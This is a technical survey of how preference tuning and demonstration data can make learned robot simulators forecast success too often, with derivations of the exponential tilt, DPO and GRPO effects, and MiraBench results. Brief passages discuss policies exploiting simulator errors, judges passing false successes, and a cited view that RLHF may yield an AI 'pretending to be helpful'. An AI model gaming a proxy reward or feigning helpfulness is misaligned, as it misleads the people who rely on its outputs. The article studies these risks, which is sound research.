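# Preference-Tuned World Models and the Risk of Optimistic Simulators

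## Learned simulators, preference tuning and what optimism means

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is trained on recorded data to predict what an agent will observe next if it takes a given action. Robotics groups use these models in place of physical trials, which take up robot time and require someone to reset the scene after each attempt. Most recent models for robots generate video. An engineer supplies a camera image and a sequence of arm movements, and the model returns the frames it predicts the camera would record.

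Suppose a robot's gripper closes two centimetres to one side of a cup and misses it, but the generated video of the same movements shows the gripper lifting the cup. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, call this an "interaction hallucination", a successful outcome that the executed action does not support. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeV2W*, deliberately provoked one. They shifted a correct grasping sequence for a Franka arm sideways, once by 2 cm and once by 10 cm. With the 2 cm shift, their simulator still showed a successful grasp, although errors of that size make the real arm fail.

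Chen and colleagues attribute their model's optimism to its training data. The model learned mostly from expert demonstrations, which encourages it to "recover" minor errors that a real arm would not recover from. Its training compares generated video with recorded video and does not use anyone's preferences. But preference tuning could plausibly produce the same optimism. Developers now routinely tune generative models toward outputs that people or AI judges rate highly, and a judge may well prefer a lifted cup to one left on the table. Separate evidence is needed to show whether such tuning makes a simulator forecast success too often.

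### A distribution over futures

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term "world model" applied to dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that produce observations and actions together. This section uses a narrower sense, in which the model predicts the future conditional on actions. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, write the simulator as a probability distribution p(v | o, a), where o is the first observation, a is the sequence of actions and v is the future that follows. A simulator is faithful if this distribution matches the real environment's distribution over futures, given the same o and a.

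A learned simulator has to predict a distribution over futures because one image rarely determines what happens next. The same push may slide a cup or topple it, depending on friction that a camera can't see. The predicted future can be text as well as video, so a language model can act as a simulator by reading a description of a situation and an action and writing what follows. As Zhu points out, internet text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so ordinary next-word training already provides some training in this kind of prediction.

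A policy is the rule or network that chooses the agent's actions. Zhu defines it as a mapping from the history so far and the task to a distribution over actions. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The simulator predicts what would happen if the robot made those movements.

The policy and the simulator form a loop, which Wang and colleagues describe. The policy receives camera images and the robot's joint positions and returns a short chunk of actions. The simulator predicts the resulting images and joint positions, which become the policy's next input. Only the first observation comes from the real world. A rollout is one run through this loop from a starting situation, or one run on the physical robot.

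### Why likelihood training aims at true frequencies

Predictive models are usually trained by likelihood, which means adjusting them until they give high probability to what the recordings show. Suppose the same situation and action occur together a hundred times in the data, and the cup rises in thirty of them. If the model gives the rise a probability of q, its average loss is −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q). This loss is lowest where its slope is zero, at 0.3/q = 0.7/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.3. Any other forecast gives a higher loss. An optimistic forecast of 0.6, for example, raises it from 0.61 to 0.79.

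*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general form for language models, in which the usual cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two match. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence across the set would reduce the loss. They argue that training should make this correction, provided the model can easily learn it.

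The "true frequencies" are those in the data, so if operators threw away their failed attempts, the model will learn that attempts succeed. The data also need varied actions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) warns that a predictor fitted to recorded actions does not necessarily predict what would happen if somebody chose a different one. For example, skilled operators close the gripper only when it is around the cup, so their recordings contain very little about closing it anywhere else. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this point in *World Models Dream of Success*: if each situation in the data comes with just one action, a predictor that ignores actions can fit the outcomes exactly as well as one that uses them.

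Most video models are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted recordings. The exact likelihood of a finished video generally can't be computed under these models, but they are still trained to match the distribution of recorded futures, and nothing in the loss rewards predicting favorable outcomes.

### Planning, training and evaluation

A planner uses the simulator to choose actions before the robot arm moves. Chen and colleagues sample many candidate action sequences, run each one in the simulator, keep those whose final frame is closest to an image of the goal, and sample new sequences similar to those. The robot then carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

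In policy training, the policy practices inside the simulator. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, in which the policy tries actions, a scorer rates the predicted outcomes, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the scorer can be a vision-language model that evaluates the generated frames, and that such a model can hallucinate and mislead the policy.

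Policy evaluation measures how well a fixed policy performs. The simulator runs the policy from many starting images, and a person or a vision-language model (a VLM judge) marks whether each rollout completed the task. The share of successes estimates the real success rate. Developers also use the scores to rank policies, which can work even if every score is too high.

### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model further toward outputs that people or AI judges rate more highly. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: training a language model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against that reward model.

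The reward model stands in for the human rater. It is trained on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, each labeled with the output the rater preferred. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the model gives each output a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states that this score is a proxy, since nobody can observe the true human reward directly.

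Pushing a model hard against a proxy tends to end badly, so the recipe includes a brake. Write p₀ for the original model and p for the tuned one. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀).

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's probabilities move away from the original model's. β sets the penalty's strength, so a small β allows a large shift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as discouraging drift from a known reference distribution. Because it keeps the tuned model close to the original, the penalty helps a simulator only to the extent that the original was accurate.

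Most preference tuning uses one of three algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples outputs, makes those with rewards above an estimated baseline more likely, and clips each update to keep it small. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so that the model favours the preferred output of each pair more strongly than the original model did.

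In papers on these algorithms, "the policy" means the model being trained, even when that model is a simulator. This is confusing because the robot has its own policy, which tuning the simulator does not change.

All of this also applies to video. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods and distinguishes pretraining, which optimises likelihood over broad data, from post-training, which steers the model toward chosen behaviour. In diffusion models, each denoising step counts as an action. Developers have already applied post-training to simulators. *WorldReward* (2026) tunes HY-WorldPlay 1.5, a world model that responds to camera movements, using a reward model that compares two videos and picks the better one separately for action execution and for visual quality.

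Reinforcement learning on a simulator does not have to involve preferences, however. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses an algorithm from the same family, but rewards the simulator for resembling what the camera recorded rather than for matching preferences. It samples 16 continuations from a shared history and scores them with standard measures of image similarity.

### Improving an action, reporting a forecast

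A chatbot's reply is an action, and there is no true frequency of replies that it ought to reproduce. If people prefer clear answers to muddled ones, the purpose of tuning is to make clear answers more common. A simulator, however, produces forecasts, and it shouldn't assign a higher probability to a gripper lifting a cup just because people want that to happen. To get the cup lifted more often, they have to change how the gripper moves. The forecast helps them find a better movement because it isn't skewed toward the outcome they want.

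In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) distinguish base language models, which learn to predict arbitrary text, from RLHF models, which are trained into agents that pursue goals. They suggest the conflict between the two may be fundamental, because an agent that writes a long, coherent answer needs its own future words to be predictable, while a world model has to preserve the real uncertainty about what comes next. This would explain why a tuned model's predictions narrow, but not why they would narrow towards success, since the model could just as easily become overconfident about failure. A related theory from Nakkiran and colleagues gives a reason to expect calibration in base models, but not in instruction-tuned ones.

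Optimism also requires the reward to favour success among the possible futures of the *same* action. It might, since a rater who sees only two clips and the instruction "pick up the cup" has an obvious reason to choose the clip where the cup goes up. But a rater who also sees the commanded movement, or the recording of what really happened, could choose the accurate failure. A reward for plausible physics could even discourage false success, because a cup that rises beside a closed gripper looks wrong. Preference tuning alone therefore doesn't establish the risk, which depends on what the raters saw and what they were asked to judge.

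### Optimism, and things that look like it

A simulator is optimistic if it predicts success more often than the same actions succeed in reality. A single rollout that shows success for actions that fail in reality is a false success, which *DreamTrue* (2026) counts as a false positive. One false success is little evidence of optimism, because even a perfect simulator can produce one. If a grasp works three times in ten, a perfect simulator will show it working three times in ten, and some of those successful rollouts will be paired with real attempts that failed.

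Yang and colleagues measure something slightly different under the name "optimism bias". They start with a recorded action sequence that succeeds and alter it so that it should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. An altered sequence like this, tried from the same starting situation, is a counterfactual action. Their measure is the share of these sequences for which the simulator still shows success, from 0 (it preserves every failure) to 1 (it always predicts success). The test is good at exposing false successes, but it doesn't count successes that the simulator shows as failures. If 50 of 100 action sequences work in reality, a simulator that turns ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures still predicts the correct total of 50 successes, even though it shows success for 20% of the failing sequences.

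Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the forecasts distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful action gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failing one, where 0.5 is chance level. A simulator that gives every action a 50% chance, in a world where half of them work, is calibrated and not optimistic, but it is useless for choosing between actions. Another simulator might add ten percentage points to every forecast and still rank the actions perfectly. Xu and colleagues call a model "failure-insensitive" if its predictions do not distinguish success from failure. They warn that adding failures to the training data may just lower every forecast, which would reduce optimism without making the model better at spotting a bad grasp.

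Generated videos have no success labels, so an inflated score can come from a simulator that generates false successes or from a judge that marks failures as successes. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) addresses the second problem by telling its VLM judge to watch for three artefacts: an object that moves without the gripper touching it, an object that keeps moving toward the goal after the gripper has withdrawn, and a goal state that appears after a jump between frames. The judge must also name what caused the outcome before it can mark the task as done. *WorldGym* (2025) also stresses that the judge needs a low false-positive rate to avoid overestimating the policy's value. Real footage with known outcomes can be used to test the judge separately from the simulator. If the judge passes real failures, it is too lenient. When such a judge also supplies the reward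 for tuning, the simulator can learn to generate the false successes it accepts.

Luck can inflate a policy's score even in a perfectly accurate simulator. If twenty policies each succeed half the time and each gets twenty rollouts, the best score will be around 70% by chance, but the policy that earned it will still succeed only about half the time on the real robot. Running new rollouts of that policy should bring its score back down. New rollouts don't correct for model exploitation, where a policy scores well by using the simulator's errors, because the same errors will affect the new rollouts. They don't remove optimism either. Checking for either problem requires running the same actions on the real robot and comparing the results.

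## How tuning toward a reward changes forecast probabilities

If raters do prefer the lifted cup and tuning works as intended, the KL-penalised objective has a single best solution, which determines how far each forecast moves. This result assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. The solution therefore shows the direction in which tuning pushes a simulator, but real training may stop well short of it.

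### The exponential tilt

Take one starting observation o and one action sequence a. The simulator gives each possible future v a probability p(v), and tuning looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(v) r(v) − β Σ p(v) log( p(v) / p₀(v) ),

where p₀ is the original model and r(v) is the reward for showing future v. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(v) is zero:

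r(v) − β ( log( p(v) / p₀(v) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Solving for p(v) gives

p(v | o, a) = p₀(v | o, a) · exp( r(v)/β ) / Z.

Tuning applies an exponential tilt to the original probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each future by a factor that grows exponentially with that future's reward, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to one.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a shorter proof. For any distribution p, the objective equals β [ log Z − KL(p ‖ p\*) ], where p\* is the tilted distribution, so the objective is highest exactly when p matches p\*. After likelihood training has fitted a simulator to the frequencies in the recordings, KL-penalised tuning fits it to the tilted version of those frequencies.

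Each pair of o and a has its own Z, so a bonus that applies equally to every future of an action cancels out. If raters like careful movements and score every outcome of a careful movement one point higher, the forecast for that movement doesn't change. Only reward differences among futures of the same action change the forecast. The tilt also can't raise the probability of a future that the original model gave zero probability, although neural networks rarely assign exactly zero to anything.

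### A reward for success

Let the reward be 1 if the future shows success and 0 if it shows failure, and let s be the original probability of success. After the tilt, the probability of success is

s·e^(1/β) / ( 1 − s + s·e^(1/β) ).

Tuning raises the log-odds of success, log( s/(1 − s) ), by exactly 1/β for every action, good or bad. The table below shows the tuned forecasts. Its left column holds the true success rates if the original simulator was accurate.

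| True success rate | Forecast at β = 1 | Forecast at β = 0.5 | Forecast at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 40% | 64% | 83% | 99% |
| 80% | 92% | 97% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.2, an action that really works once in a hundred tries would succeed in more than half of simulated tries. The tuning also makes rare failures rarer. A grasp that really fails once in a hundred tries would fail about once in 14,700 simulated ones, so a developer using the simulator to look for accidents would almost never see that failure.

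Because every action's log-odds move by the same amount, the tilt keeps actions from one starting situation in the right order, though averages over many situations can change order. It also shrinks the differences between the actions' probabilities. Actions with true success rates of 40% and 80% get forecasts of 99.0% and 99.8%. In a hundred rollouts of each, a developer would expect about one failure from the first and probably none from the second, a difference too small to be much help in choosing between them.

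The value of β alone is a poor guide to how much tuning changes a forecast, because the same β shifts the forecasts for different actions by different numbers of percentage points. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% success rate takes a β of about 0.23 if the original model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. The effect also depends on the scale of the reward. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

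β can be very small in current practice. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which tunes image generators, uses 0.01 for text-to-image generation and 0.02 for image editing. If success earned one point more reward than failure, those settings would add 100 and 50 to the log-odds of success at the optimum, making success virtually certain. Training would end long before reaching that optimum, so with β this small, the main limits on drift are how long training runs and what the model can learn.

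A developer might instead measure the KL divergence after tuning and take a small number as reassurance. It shouldn't reassure them much. By Dymetman's formula, the cheapest way to raise a success rate from s to μ costs

μ log( μ/s ) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ)/(1 − s) ).

Raising the predicted probability of success from 40% to 83% requires a KL divergence of 0.39 nats from the original model, and making success certain requires 0.92. These are totals for the whole rollout, regardless of its length. In a video model, changes to lighting and texture that nobody would mind could produce a larger divergence.

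### DPO, GRPO and tuning without a penalty

DPO shares this optimum. Solving the tilt for the reward gives r(v) = β log( p(v)/p₀(v) ) + β log Z. When a rater compares two futures of the same action, β log Z cancels in the difference between their rewards, which therefore depends only on the probabilities that the tuned and original models give to the two futures. DPO puts that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to predict the raters' choices.

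Under that formula, the size of the reward gap depends on how consistently raters prefer success. If they pick the successful future over the failed one in 60% of comparisons, and all successes score alike and all failures score alike, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the optimum adds about 4 to the log-odds of success, which raises the forecast from a true 40% to 97.5%. Even a mild preference can therefore produce a very optimistic forecast if the penalty is weak.

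GRPO matches the tilt only approximately, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If the current model succeeds with probability p, the target log-odds for the next round exceed the original model's by 1/( β √(p(1 − p)) ), ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero. This shift is at least 2/β and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. With β = 1 and a true rate of 40%, Mroueh's recursion gives 84%, 91% and 96% in the first three rounds and eventually reaches nearly 100%, while the plain tilt stops at 64%.

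Mroueh also proves that any success rate at which this process settles is higher than the original rate. Developers want this increase in a model that solves maths problems, but in a simulator rewarded for showing success, it is a bias toward success.

In practice the shift can be much smaller. Mroueh tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on school maths problems with β = 0.1, and its success rate on held-out problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. At the ideal optimum, a problem that the model originally solved 21% of the time would be solved more than 99.9% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from testing on new problems, and part may come from sampling. Training drew 16 answers per question, so if the model had a 1% chance of answering correctly, all 16 would be wrong 85% of the time. They would then all get the same reward, and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. Mroueh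 found that the success rate barely changed on problems the original model never solved. The jump from 1% to 60% in the table is therefore the least likely to occur in practice, unless the simulator generalises from actions that succeed more often.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that with no KL penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. They argue that this happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A simulator rewarded 1 for success and 0 for failure would therefore show success every time. The reward also wouldn't favor varied successes because, as Dymetman points out, a model that always gives one valid output scores as well as one that preserves the original variety.

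A KL penalty prevents collapse only if it is strong enough. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the penalty only counteracts. Dymetman demonstrates the effect on strings of three symbols, where a string is valid if its first and last symbols match. The tuned model generates each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the tilted distribution. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on just one of them. The other six valid strings should share about half the probability but get almost none.

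Larger models may lose outputs in a similar way. *ARMOR* (2026) tracks two versions of the KL divergence while tuning language models. Raising β sharply reduced the version that the penalty controls, but reduced the opposite version much more slowly. The opposite version grows when the tuned model drops outputs that the original would have produced. In a simulator, the dropped outputs could include particular ways of failing, such as a cup tipping over instead of slipping, and a robot may need to react differently to each.

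### Tuning as conditioning

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior. Dymetman shows that for a 0/1 reward, the tilted distribution approaches the original model conditioned on success as β approaches zero. At that limit, the simulator shows what would happen if the robot made a given movement and the movement worked. This can accurately describe successful attempts, but it is useless for deciding whether to make the attempt because it assumes success.

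Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, apply this idea to language models. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" on the world would record, and prompting and tuning as two ways to condition the prediction. With a KL penalty, β controls the strength of the update. They call it "plausible, but uncertain" that RLHF produces a conditioned predictor, since it might instead produce an agent that pursues the reward. The same doubt applies to simulators, and the Bayesian reading describes the ideal optimum better than it describes any trained network.

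They observe that a developer can condition a model only on what its cameras show. In their example, a camera points at a diamond in a vault, and a model conditioned on seeing the diamond may predict that a thief has put a picture of it in front of the lens. Likewise, a reward from a judge of robot videos conditions the simulator on the cup *appearing* to rise.

They also point out that later information changes what a model infers about earlier events. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. Similarly, if a marginal grasp succeeds, the cup was probably light or the surface rough. A simulator conditioned on success could therefore leave its physics unchanged and simulate a lighter cup. That false success would be harder to catch than a cup floating beside a closed gripper, because every frame would look right.

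A model conditioned on preference scores can still make forecasts. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, studies a method that attaches preference scores to text during pretraining, so the model learns what text looks like at each score. A simulator could learn the same way from recordings with success labels. The developer could then set the label to "success" to see a successful attempt, or let the model predict the label to get a forecast.

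### Control as inference

Researchers in control theory had already met this problem while working on policies. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews an approach that treats choosing actions as inference. It adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step, meaning "this step was optimal". When rewards are zero or negative, the probability of a "yes" is exp(reward). The method conditions on every step being optimal and infers which actions the agent probably took.

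If each action has only one possible result, this works well. If results are uncertain, conditioning on optimality changes the dynamics along with the actions. The method infers that the agent acted well and also that it got lucky. Levine shows the effect on the backup, the step that computes the value of an action from the values of the states that may follow it. An ordinary backup adds the immediate reward to the average value, E[V]. Conditioning replaces that average with log E[exp(V)], or, with a temperature β,

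β log E[ exp( V/β ) ].

A single very good outcome can dominate this expression even if bad outcomes are more likely, so the agent seeks risk. The same expression appears in preference tuning. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives identities that imply the highest attainable value of the KL-penalised objective is β log E[exp(r/β)], where the average is over the original model's outputs.

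*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang et al., 2022) includes a small decision problem in which the damage is easy to calculate. One action yields +10 or −10 and the other yields 6 or 4, each with equal probability. Their averages are 0 and 5, so the second action is better. With β = 1, the risk-seeking backup gives the first action a value of 9.3 and the second 5.4, so it selects the first. With β = 10, the values are 4.3 and 5.05, so it correctly selects the second.

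Planning with a tuned simulator can be worse than using this backup. The backup's value already includes the KL penalty for changing the dynamics, but a planner that simply averages the returns in simulated rollouts omits that penalty. In the same example, if tuning at β = 10 has tilted the outcome probabilities, the planner will estimate 7.6 for the gamble and 5.1 for the safer action, so it will take the gamble.

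Levine attributes the risk-seeking to the method giving the agent partial control over its environment. An agent with that control would sensibly use it to remove unlikely but disastrous outcomes, but a real robot doesn't have it. He fixes this by holding the dynamics at p(next state | state, action) during inference and letting only the policy change, which returns the backup to the ordinary average E[V]. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, confirm the diagnosis by proving that the unrestricted method's policy is a limiting case of risk-seeking control. They also prove that the risk-seeking and risk-neutral versions of the problem have the same solution when the dynamics are deterministic.

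For robotics, Levine's remedy suggests applying the reward to the policy or the planner and leaving the simulator on its likelihood objective. Preference-tuning the simulator instead changes the dynamics and leaves the policy unchanged. Even in a deterministic environment, a simulator given only an image still has several possible futures for the tilt to reweight.

### Sequence models of actions and outcomes

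Villaflor and colleagues found the same fault in models that learn actions and outcomes as one sequence. Decision Transformer takes a desired return, meaning a total reward, and predicts the actions that accompany it in the data. Trajectory Transformer predicts actions, states and rewards together and searches for a continuation with a high return. Neither separates what the agent decides from what happens to it, so both would choose the gamble in the example above, because +10 is the highest return that either action can produce.

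Villaflor and colleagues tested Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer on a simple driving task in which one car follows another along a straight road. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and half the time it speeds away, with no way for the following car to predict which. The following car earns reward for distance and loses 100 points for a crash. When Decision Transformer's target return was set to the highest in the data, it crashed every time the leading car braked, which was half of all runs. With its default search, Trajectory Transformer never crashed but did little better than plain imitation. With a more aggressive search, it crashed in about 8% of runs because the search selected a predicted future in which both cars kept going at full speed.

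An alternative, SPLT Transformer, learns separate models for the policy and the world. It generates several ways of driving, predicts several responses to each, and picks the one whose worst predicted outcome is best. It never crashed and earned 78.5 points, almost matching the 78.6 earned by the best controller that had supplied the training data.

Results in the driving simulator CARLA were less clear-cut. On a benchmark in dense town traffic, SPLT Transformer completed 96% of routes, against 89% for Trajectory Transformer and 92% for Decision Transformer with the maximum target. On a harder benchmark with lane changes and highways, SPLT Transformer scored 68.5, against 55.7 and 63.4 respectively. But Decision Transformer with the maximum target had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre there, 1.7 against 1.9, and with a hand-tuned target it scored 70.4, higher than SPLT Transformer.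 Worst-case planning may also account for some of SPLT Transformer's advantage, since Villaflor and colleagues changed the planner when they separated the models. The braking task is much stronger evidence that optimism caused the crashes.

None of these driving models underwent preference tuning. Their optimism arises when the agent selects an action. In the two-action example, Trajectory Transformer can forecast every outcome correctly and still choose badly, which better planning can fix. In a preference-tuned simulator, the forecast itself would be optimistic, so a planner would be too optimistic even if it averaged properly over possible futures.

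### Rewards that do not favour success

Real rewards are rarely a clean 1 for success and 0 for failure, and those for video usually mix several qualities. The tilt still gives a general rule. For a given action, tuning multiplies the odds of success by

( average of exp(r/β) over successful futures ) / ( average of exp(r/β) over failed futures ),

with both averages taken over the original model's futures. If the two averages are equal, the forecast doesn't move. A reward for sharp images, for example, causes no optimism if sharpness is equally common in successes and failures. If the reward favours failures, the ratio falls below one and the simulator becomes pessimistic.

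A reward for agreement with what really happened doesn't favour success either, but it makes the simulator overconfident in whichever outcome is more common. Suppose the reward is 1 when the predicted outcome matches the recorded one, and an action succeeds in 40% of its recordings. A predicted success then earns 0.4 on average and a predicted failure earns 0.6. At β = 0.2, the optimum lowers the forecast of success from 40% to 20%. For an action with a true success rate of 80%, it raises the forecast to 99%. If most actions in use succeed more often than they fail, the overall success count will still be too high. The problem disappears when the observation and the action determine the outcome, because agreement then means being right.

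### Indirect routes to optimism

A reward can also favour success without measuring it directly. Failures may look untidy to raters, with objects rolling out of view or ending at odd angles, so a reward for tidiness could raise the forecast probability of success. This is a hypothesis, and the percentages in the following example are invented. Suppose 90% of successful futures look tidy, only 50% of failed ones do, and the reward is 1 for a tidy clip. At β = 0.5, the rule above turns a true 40% chance of success into a forecast of 52%. Lowering β further can't raise the forecast above 54.5%, which is the success rate among tidy futures in the original model. A reward for success itself has no such ceiling and can push the forecast as close to 100% as the developer allows.

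Tuning might also raise forecasts of success because of how training footage is selected, though this too is a hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues note that many different conditions can fit the same reward. Tuning a language model for helpfulness might condition it on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Similarly, rewarding a simulator for steady, well-lit robot videos could condition it on the clip being a polished demonstration. People who publish demonstrations mostly choose attempts that worked, so the simulator would also show success more often.

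Collapse could have a similar effect. If tuning narrows a simulator to the futures it can represent most easily, and it learned mostly from successful attempts, those futures will probably be successes. A simulator that learned mostly from failures might narrow toward failure instead. Before tuning, a developer could test for any of these mechanisms by sampling many futures for the same action from the original simulator, having people mark which ones succeed, and comparing the average of exp(r/β) for the successes and the failures.

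## Optimism that comes from the training data

The exponential tilt starts from the original simulator's forecasts, which in robotics are often too optimistic even before preference tuning. The main suspected cause is the training data. Robotics groups collect demonstrations to teach policies how to do a task, so they rely on skilled operators and have little reason to keep failed attempts. Yang and colleagues point out that failures are rare in these datasets and sometimes absent.

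### Success predicted from the opening frame

Yang and colleagues suggest that a simulator trained on such data behaves as if it multiplied two factors:

p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) · p_residual(v | o, a).

The prior depends only on the opening observation o, and the residual is the adjustment for the actions a. Suppose 95% of recordings that open with a gripper above a cup end in success, or odds of 19 to 1. A grip at half strength should make success very unlikely, but if the model has learned only to divide the odds by four when the grip is weak, it will still forecast success 83% of the time. Preference tuning with a one-point reward for success at β = 1 would raise that to 93%.

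The equation is a hypothesis about how these models behave. Xu and colleagues give a reason for the residual to be so weak by proving that a predictor can ignore actions when each situation comes with just one. They also consider data that contain the same situation twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with an action that fails. A predictor that ignores actions must give both the same forecast. The best such forecast is 50%, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on each. A predictor that uses the actions can bring the loss close to zero. Together, the results show that training on demonstrations does little to penalize a network for ignoring actions, but they don't show that a real network will ignore them.

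Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, test whether a model uses the actions it is given by shuffling them among clips and measuring how much the prediction error rises. If it hardly rises, the model is generating plausible video while largely ignoring the actions, a fault they call action-marginalized hallucination. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on simulated control tasks and tested it on ten new ones, where shuffling multiplied the error by only 1.12. After further training on 50 runs per task, the figure was 2.04 with expert demonstrations and 2.42 with recordings of people playing freely. Both kinds of data taught the model to use actions, though the more varied free play helped more.

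*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) provides another counterexample. Its simulator, Prophet, was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations from a robot dataset, yet it generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. These examples show that a simulator fine-tuned only on successes can still generate failures, but there are too few of them to show how often it generates one when it should.

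In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) find that existing robot video models often fail to respond to counterfactual actions, and they also attribute this to expert demonstrations. To address it, they pretrain on about 44,000 hours of first-person human video, which covers far more kinds of activity. This slightly improved image similarity on a test set that includes reaches missing their object. However, image similarity is a weak test of optimism, because images of a cup in the hand and a cup on the table may differ in only a small part of the frame.

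### MiraBench

Yang and colleagues defined optimism bias for the MiraBench benchmark as the share of failing counterfactual actions that a simulator shows succeeding. The main results are failure preservation scores, equal to one minus that share, so higher is better. The test changes the recorded commands in one of six ways.

| Alteration | Change to the commands | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
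| Weak grip | Halve the left-hand commands from 40% of the way through | The object slips |
| Premature release | Cut the left-hand commands to 2% between 40% and 80% | The object drops in mid-air |
| Carry slip | Run the hand commands a quarter of the sequence early | The hand opens before the arm arrives |
| Contact oscillation | Add three cycles of shaking to both arms during contact | No stable grasp forms |
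| Wrist tilt | Turn both wrists by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees | The hand meets the object at a bad angle |
| Approach overshoot | Scale the left arm's joint commands by 1.3 during the approach | The hand misses the object |

Every task gets the weak grip, the premature release and one other alteration chosen to suit the task. Six of the 12 model configurations take these commands as numbers. The other six take text, so Yang and colleagues describe the failure in the prompt, for instance by specifying a grip of only 0.1 newton. The text models get an easier test because the prompt may state outright that the robot lets go too soon.

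In the main results below, task completion is the percentage of clips that show the task completed when the simulator receives the ordinary instructions or commands. "GR1" marks models trained further on recordings from the GR-1 humanoid robot.

| Model | Input | Task completion | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92 | 23.1 |
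| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 70 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100 | 35.9 |

Every model that takes commands preserved fewer than half of the failures. Describing the failures in words instead of giving commands raised Cosmos-GR1 14B's score only from 15.4 to 30.8. Kling completed every ordinary task but preserved only about a third of the failures described in its prompts.

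The most relevant comparison for tuning is between the two 2B versions of DreamDojo. Training on GR-1 data raised task completion from 14 to 92 and lowered failure preservation from 48.7 to 23.1. This training was supervised. Gao and colleagues reset the layer that takes the robot's actions as input, then fine-tuned the whole network to reproduce recorded video, using a loss with no ratings or comparisons. If the drop in failure preservation is real, ordinary training on successful recordings can make a simulator more optimistic, and researchers studying preference tuning have to rule out this effect before attributing optimism to the preferences.

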